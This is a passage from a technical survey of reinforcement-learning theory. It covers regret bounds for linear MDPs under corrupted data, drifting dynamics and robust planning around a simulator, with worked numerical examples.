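In the experiments, the features are the last hidden layer of a neural network trained on the learner's data, and the learner fits a Bayesian linear regression on those features. On standard continuous-control benchmarks, this method needed less data than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as model-free ones. The theorem treats the features as given and the linear model as exact, so it has no term for the error of a learned layer. The experiments are evidence that learned features can work, but they do not measure $\zeta$ or test how the bound depends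 on it.

### Linear motion combined with a linear MDP

A designer who knows part of the dynamics can leave that part out of the feature model altogether. Al Makdah, Kosut and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs*, study a controlled system in a random environment, such as a battery that serves an uncertain demand for power. They make four main assumptions:

- The system moves as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$, without noise, and the learner knows $A$ and $B$.
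- The environment's state $s_t$ follows $P_t(s'\mid s) = \langle\phi(s),\mu_t(s')\rangle$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown measures $\mu_t$.
- The control $u_t$ has no influence on the environment.
- The cost is a known quadratic function of $x$, $s$ and $u$, and it need not be linear in the features.

The state $x$ moves deterministically through a continuous space, so no finite feature map makes the combined process a linear MDP. The optimal Q-function nevertheless has an explicit form,

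$$Q_t^*(x,s,u) = c(x,s,u) + z^\top G_{t+1}z + \sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s)\big(2z^\top h_i + q_i\big), \qquad z = Ax+Bu,$$

where $c$ is the cost and the learner can compute the matrix $G_{t+1}$ in advance from a standard equation of control theory. Only the vectors $h_i$ and the numbers $q_i$ are unknown. If $x$ has $n$ coordinates, that makes $d(n+1)$ numbers per step. Because the expression is quadratic in $u$, the best control has a closed formula, and the learner doesn't have to search over actions.

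As in the earlier battery operator example, the learner needs no exploration bonus. With $T$ steps per episode and $L$ episodes, the regret is of order $T\sqrt{dL}$. Al Makdah and colleagues also prove that the system remains stable under the learned controls. They leave the cases where $A$ and $B$ are unknown or the motion is noisy to future work.

The analysis assumes an exactly linear environment and has no misspecification term. An approximately linear environment should be less of a problem here than in a general linear MDP, because the environment's states have the same distribution in every episode and the learner does not have to extrapolate beyond its data. A nonlinear plant would be a bigger problem, because the quadratic form of the Q-function depends on the exact equation for $x$.

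## What can be guaranteed when data are corrupted or the environment changes?

The guarantees so far assume that one fixed process produces all the data and that the learner will keep acting in it. Either assumption can fail even when the features are perfect. Researchers call these failures "misspecification", the same term they use for poor features, although the problems need different measures of error and different remedies.

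| Problem | Example with the factory machine | Measure of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The features cannot express the dynamics | the machine fails abruptly above some strain | uniform error $\zeta$ |
| An adversary alters some episodes | a saboteur interferes on 100 days | corruption budget $C$ |
| The dynamics drift during learning | the machine ages | variation budget $B$ |
| Deployment differs from training | the learner trains on a simulator of the machine | radius $\rho$ of a set of models |

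Poor features can reduce reward in every episode, however long the learner runs. With corruption or drift, the average loss can still go to zero, provided the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$. A change at deployment is a third case, because the learner gets no data from the deployment environment.

### A budget for corrupted episodes

Suppose that the true process is exactly linear, that rewards are scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and that an adversary may change the transitions and rewards in any episode. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) measures the corruption at the state-action pair the learner visits. Take the reward plus the expected value of a function of the next state with values between 0 and 1. The corruption is the largest change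 the adversary causes in this sum, over all such functions. If only the transitions change, it equals the total variation distance between the corrupted and true transitions. The budget $C$ limits the sum of the corruption over all episodes, separately for each step $h$. With $C = 100$, the adversary can completely rewrite 100 episodes or shift the transition probabilities by 0.01 in 10,000 episodes.

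For linear MDPs, Ye and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^2K} + dHC$. With rewards of up to 1 per step, both terms are $H$ times larger:

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{d^3H^4K} + dH^2C.$$

The first term is the regret of LSVI-UCB without corruption. The second term, which is due to corruption, equals the first when $C = \sqrt{dK}$. With ten features and ten million episodes, an adversary can corrupt 10,000 episodes before the second term exceeds the first.

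Widening the bonus of LSVI-UCB is not enough to get this bound. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) shows this with a one-step problem that has a single feature. The reward equals the feature, but the adversary reverses its sign in the first $C$ rounds. In those rounds the learner chooses between actions with features $1$ and $-1$, and afterwards between $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. The bonus is the same for both actions, whatever its size, so the learner follows the sign of its estimate. Each later observation has only $\varepsilon^2$ times the influence of an early one, so the sign stays wrong for about $C/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about a million rounds with a regret of 0.02 in each, or about 20,000 in total.

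Ye and colleagues limit this damage by giving less weight to observations in directions where the learner has little information. The method was first developed for linear contextual bandits. In a linear MDP, with rewards scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, it works as follows.

1. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty at the $i$-th observation when the learner made it. The regression gives that observation the weight $\min(1, \alpha/u_i)$.
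2. An alteration of size $c_i$ then shifts the estimate at a pair with uncertainty $u$ by at most $u\,\alpha\,c_i$. All alterations together shift it by at most $\alpha C u$.
3. With $\alpha = d/C$, this limit is $du$, which is no larger than the bonus for noise, so the bonus does not have to grow.
4. Observations with reduced weight teach the learner less. The extra bonuses that result add up to about $dC$ at each step, or $dHC$ over the $H$ steps.

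With $\alpha = 0.01$ in the one-feature example, the 100 corrupted observations have a total weight of about 1.25 instead of 100. About 12,500 uncorrupted rounds are then enough to correct the sign, and the total loss falls from 20,000 to about 450.

The table compares bounds for linear MDPs, with every factor other than $K$ and $C$ set to one. The last column assumes that the adversary rewrites 1,000 of a million episodes and that the maximum loss per episode is 1.

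| Result | Growth of regret | Needs to know $C$ | Efficient to run | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* | $C^2\sqrt K$ | no | yes | no guarantee |
| Wei and colleagues, based on LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt K + \sqrt{CK}$ | no | yes | 0.03 |
| Wei and colleagues, based on clipped regression | $\sqrt K + C$ | no | no | 0.002 |
| Ye and colleagues | $\sqrt K + C$ | yes | yes | 0.002 |

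*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave an early bound of this kind, which is useful only while $C$ is below about $K^{1/4}$, or 32 episodes in a million. The corruption term for Wei and colleagues' clipped method grows like $d^4C$, which is much better in $C$ but poor in the number of features $d$.

Wei and colleagues avoid needing to know $C$ by running several copies of a base algorithm, each with a different assumed corruption budget $2^i$. A copy with twice the budget runs in half as many episodes, so it encounters about half as much corruption, and all copies need about the same protection. If a copy with a small budget earns clearly less than one with a larger budget, the learner discards the smaller budget and starts again. Ye and colleagues note that their own algorithm can serve as the base, which gives a $\sqrt K + C$ guarantee efficiently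 without knowledge of $C$. This combination works only against an adversary that commits to its changes before seeing the learner's action.

### A fixed error uses up a growing budget

A uniform error $\zeta$ is a special case of corruption in which the adversary makes the same alteration in every episode. The budget is then $C = K\zeta$, and the corruption term becomes $\zeta dH^2K$. This is the same extra loss as in the regret theorem for LSVI-UCB, so stating the bound in terms of a budget does not remove the loss proportional to $K$.

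A learner that doesn't know the budget could assume $\sqrt{dK}$, which leaves the order of the regret unchanged. A fixed error $\zeta$ stays within that budget only for the first $d/\zeta^2$ episodes, after which the theorem of Ye and colleagues gives no guarantee.

Corruption also causes more regret than a fixed error of the same total size. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that, over enough episodes, an adversary can force any algorithm to have an expected regret of at least $(H-2)(d-1)C/64$, even if the algorithm knows $C$. The factor $d$ is therefore necessary against an adversary, whereas the regret that a fixed error adds to Sup-LSVI-UCB scales only with $\sqrt d$.

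Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, explain the difference for one-step problems. They measure corruption in two ways. The strong measure $C$ adds up the errors at the actions that the learner takes, and the weak measure $C_\infty$ adds up the largest error over all actions in each round. The best possible regret over $K$ rounds is of order

$$d\sqrt K + \min\big\{dC,\ \sqrt d\,C_\infty\big\}.$$

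With 100 features and an error of 0.01 at every action, $C$ and $C_\infty$ both equal $0.01K$. The weak bound then gives an extra loss of 0.1 per round, and the strong bound gives 1. An adversary that alters only the action the learner takes can make $C$ as large as $C_\infty$ only if it can predict that action. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $d\sqrt K + dC_\infty$, and their algorithm avoids this by choosing actions at random. Deterministic learners can still achieve a factor of $\sqrt d$ when the error is fixed, because the adversary then cannot concentrate its budget on the most damaging rounds.

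The same paper treats model error as corruption when the error shrinks as the policy improves. Suppose the error for each policy is at most $r$ times its shortfall against the best policy. The total corruption $C$ is then at most $r$ times the learner's regret. If the regret bound is $a\sqrt K + bC$ and $br$ is at most $\tfrac12$, the corruption term is at most half the regret, so the regret is at most $2a\sqrt K$. Liu and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to give the first guarantees for such errors in linear MDPs, with no loss proportional to $K$.

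*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) allows a harder adversary that can also change the true reward weights in every round, but the learner must know $C$ in advance.

If an adversary controls the transitions at one step of every episode, the budget $C$ grows in proportion to $K$ and the bounds above become useless. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study this case for tabular MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The adversary can change a policy's probability of visiting each state, but these probabilities stay fixed conditional on what happened at the adversarial steps. With $\Lambda$ consecutive adversarial steps, their regret is of order $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$, which has no term proportional to $K$. For ten states and ten actions, this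 bound falls below the maximum loss $HK$ after $10^4$ episodes if one step is adversarial and after $10^8$ if three are. Their result does not cover linear features.

### Dynamics that drift

When the environment itself changes, a fixed policy is the wrong standard of comparison. Dynamic regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode. The variation budget, in the form given by *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds up the changes between consecutive episodes:

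$$B = \sum_k\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(\sup_{s,a}\big|r_h^k(s,a)-r_h^{k+1}(s,a)\big| + \sup_{s,a}\big\|P_h^k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^{k+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big).$$

The last norm is twice the total variation distance, so if the machine's chance of breaking rises by 0.05 at each of ten steps over its lifetime, the change uses up a budget of 1, whether it is gradual or sudden.

In a drifting linear MDP the features stay the same and the transitions are exactly linear in every episode, but the measures $\mu_h$ and the reward weights change. Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, adapt LSVI-UCB by giving older episodes exponentially smaller weights. They prove dynamic regret of order

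$$d^{5/4}H^2B^{1/4}K^{3/4},$$

where their budget measures change in a similar way. Concurrent work by Zhou and others achieved the same rate by restarting LSVI-UCB from scratch at regular intervals.

The exponents follow from choosing how much data to keep. We ignore the dependence on $d$ and $H$ and suppose the learner uses only the last $W$ episodes.

- Noise costs about $1/\sqrt W$ per episode, or $K/\sqrt W$ in total.
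- A change in the dynamics affects the learner for up to $W$ episodes, until the old data are gone. The regression can multiply the resulting error by $\sqrt W$, for the same reason that $\sqrt{dk}$ appears in the proof for misspecified processes. The total cost is about $B\,W^{3/2}$.

The two terms are equal when $W = \sqrt{K/B}$, and each is then $B^{1/4}K^{3/4}$. Without the factor of $\sqrt W$ in the drift term, the rate would be $B^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. Several earlier papers on drifting linear bandits claimed this better rate, but Touati and Vincent found that the proofs in those papers wrongly omitted the factor.

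According to *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least order $B^{1/3}d^{2/3}HK^{2/3}$ on some drifting linear MDP. Wei, Dann and Zimmert report that a 2021 method by Wei and Luo has regret of order $\sqrt K + B^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ for linear MDPs, which matches the lower bound's growth in $B$ and $K$.

For $d = H = 10$ and $B = 1$, with constants and logarithms set to one, Touati and Vincent's upper bound falls below the maximum loss only after a billion episodes. If the environment changes at a steady rate, so that $B = vK$, the upper bound becomes $v^{1/4}K$ and the lower bound becomes $v^{1/3}K$, again ignoring $d$ and $H$. Steady drift therefore forces a total loss that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, much as a fixed error does. For $v = 0.0001$, the upper bound is 0.1 per episode and the lower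 bound is about 0.05.

An algorithm designed for drift also works on corrupted data, because corruption is a change in the dynamics, but with a weaker guarantee. Its bound for a corruption budget $C$ is of order $C^{1/3}K^{2/3}$. In the earlier example of 1,000 rewritten episodes in a million, this gives an average loss of 0.1 instead of 0.002. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies restarts for tabular MDPs.

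### Planning for the worst model near a simulator

A learner that trains on a simulator can prepare for the difference between the simulator and reality. A robust MDP has a nominal transition model $P^0$, which generates the data, and a set $\mathcal U(P^0)$ of models near it. The value of a policy is its value under the worst model in the set, and the learner looks for

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\,\mathcal U(P^0)} V^{\pi,P}.$$

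*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) notes that this problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, so the worst transitions can be chosen separately for each state and action. The learner can then plan backwards from the last step as usual, replacing the expected value of the next state with its lowest expected value over the set.

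The worst average need not be linear in the features, even when the nominal model is. For the factory machine with the earlier next-state values of 10 for good, 6 for worn and 0 for broken, the worst model moves as much probability as it can from good to broken. With a radius of 0.35, the worst averages are 6.1 at strain 0, 4.0 at strain 0.5 and 2.1 at strain 1. A linear function through the two end values would give 4.1 at strain 0.5. The worst averages are not linear because at full strain only 0.3 of the probability is on good, so the worst model has to take the remaining 0.05 from worn, which lowers the average less. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) makes the general point that robust linear models need an explicit extra assumption to keep the worst-case values linear.

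The standard solution builds the set feature by feature. It assumes that the features are nonnegative and add up to 1, so that each nominal measure $\mu_{h,i}^0$ is a probability distribution. The definition in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) then puts a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ around each of the $d$ distributions. For any function $V$ of the next state,

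$$\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_P[V] = \sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\min_{\mu_i:\ \|\mu_i-\mu_{h,i}^0\|_{\text{TV}}\le\rho}\mathbb E_{\mu_i}[V].$$

The minima on the right do not depend on $s$ or $a$, so the worst-case average is linear in the features. In the machine example with radius 0.35, the value at strain 0.5 is now 4.1.

Linearity alone doesn't make the problem learnable. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for some of these sets, the average shortfall of any online learner is at least of order $\rho H$, however many episodes it runs. With $\rho = 0.05$ and $H = 10$, this is about 0.5 per episode, up to a constant. This happens because a model near the simulator can lead to states that the simulator never reaches. For example, if the simulated machine never jams, the learner has no data on how to handle a jam,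 but the set may contain models in which the machine jams with probability 0.05. The paper therefore restricts its positive results to a subclass of these processes.

A learner that can query the simulator from any state does not have this problem, and for finite tables the cost of robustness is now known precisely. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study the long-run average reward under total variation sets of radius up to $\sigma$ for each state and action. Let $L_0$ and $L_\sigma$ be the largest difference that the starting state can make to future reward, relative to the long-run average, in the nominal and the robust problem. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust policy, with $\varepsilon$ below about $\sigma L_0$, the learner needs

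$$\frac{\min\{L_0,L_\sigma\}+\sigma L_\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples per state-action pair, up to logarithms and constants, and no method can do better. With $L_0 = L_\sigma = 10$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 200,000 samples, twice as many as without robustness. If $\varepsilon$ is above about $\sigma L_0$, the learner can simply plan for the simulator, because the difference between the models is too small to matter.

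The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any model that allows a transition the simulator never makes. The set therefore offers no protection against the unexpected jam, but it can include models in which rare events are much more likely. If $p$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and the radius is at least $\log(1/p)$, the worst model can make the least likely next state certain. The learner then needs only about $1/p$ samples per state-action pair, enough to see every possible next state.

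This protects the learner when the simulator's probabilities are wrong, but the linear version does not protect against wrong features. Every model in the set mixes $d$ distributions with the same weights $\phi(s,a)$. Under any such model, the distributions of the machine's next condition at strains 0.70 and 0.71 differ by at most 0.01 in total variation distance. The set therefore excludes a real machine that runs safely up to 0.70 and always breaks above it, however large the radius.

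The learner also has to estimate the centre of the set by regression on the simulator's data. If the simulator is not linear in the features, the regression amplifies the error as before. A radius of 0.01 lowers values between 0 and 10 by at most 0.1. This would cover an error of 0.1 in the data, but not the error of 0.5 that resulted from extrapolating to full strain in the earlier example.
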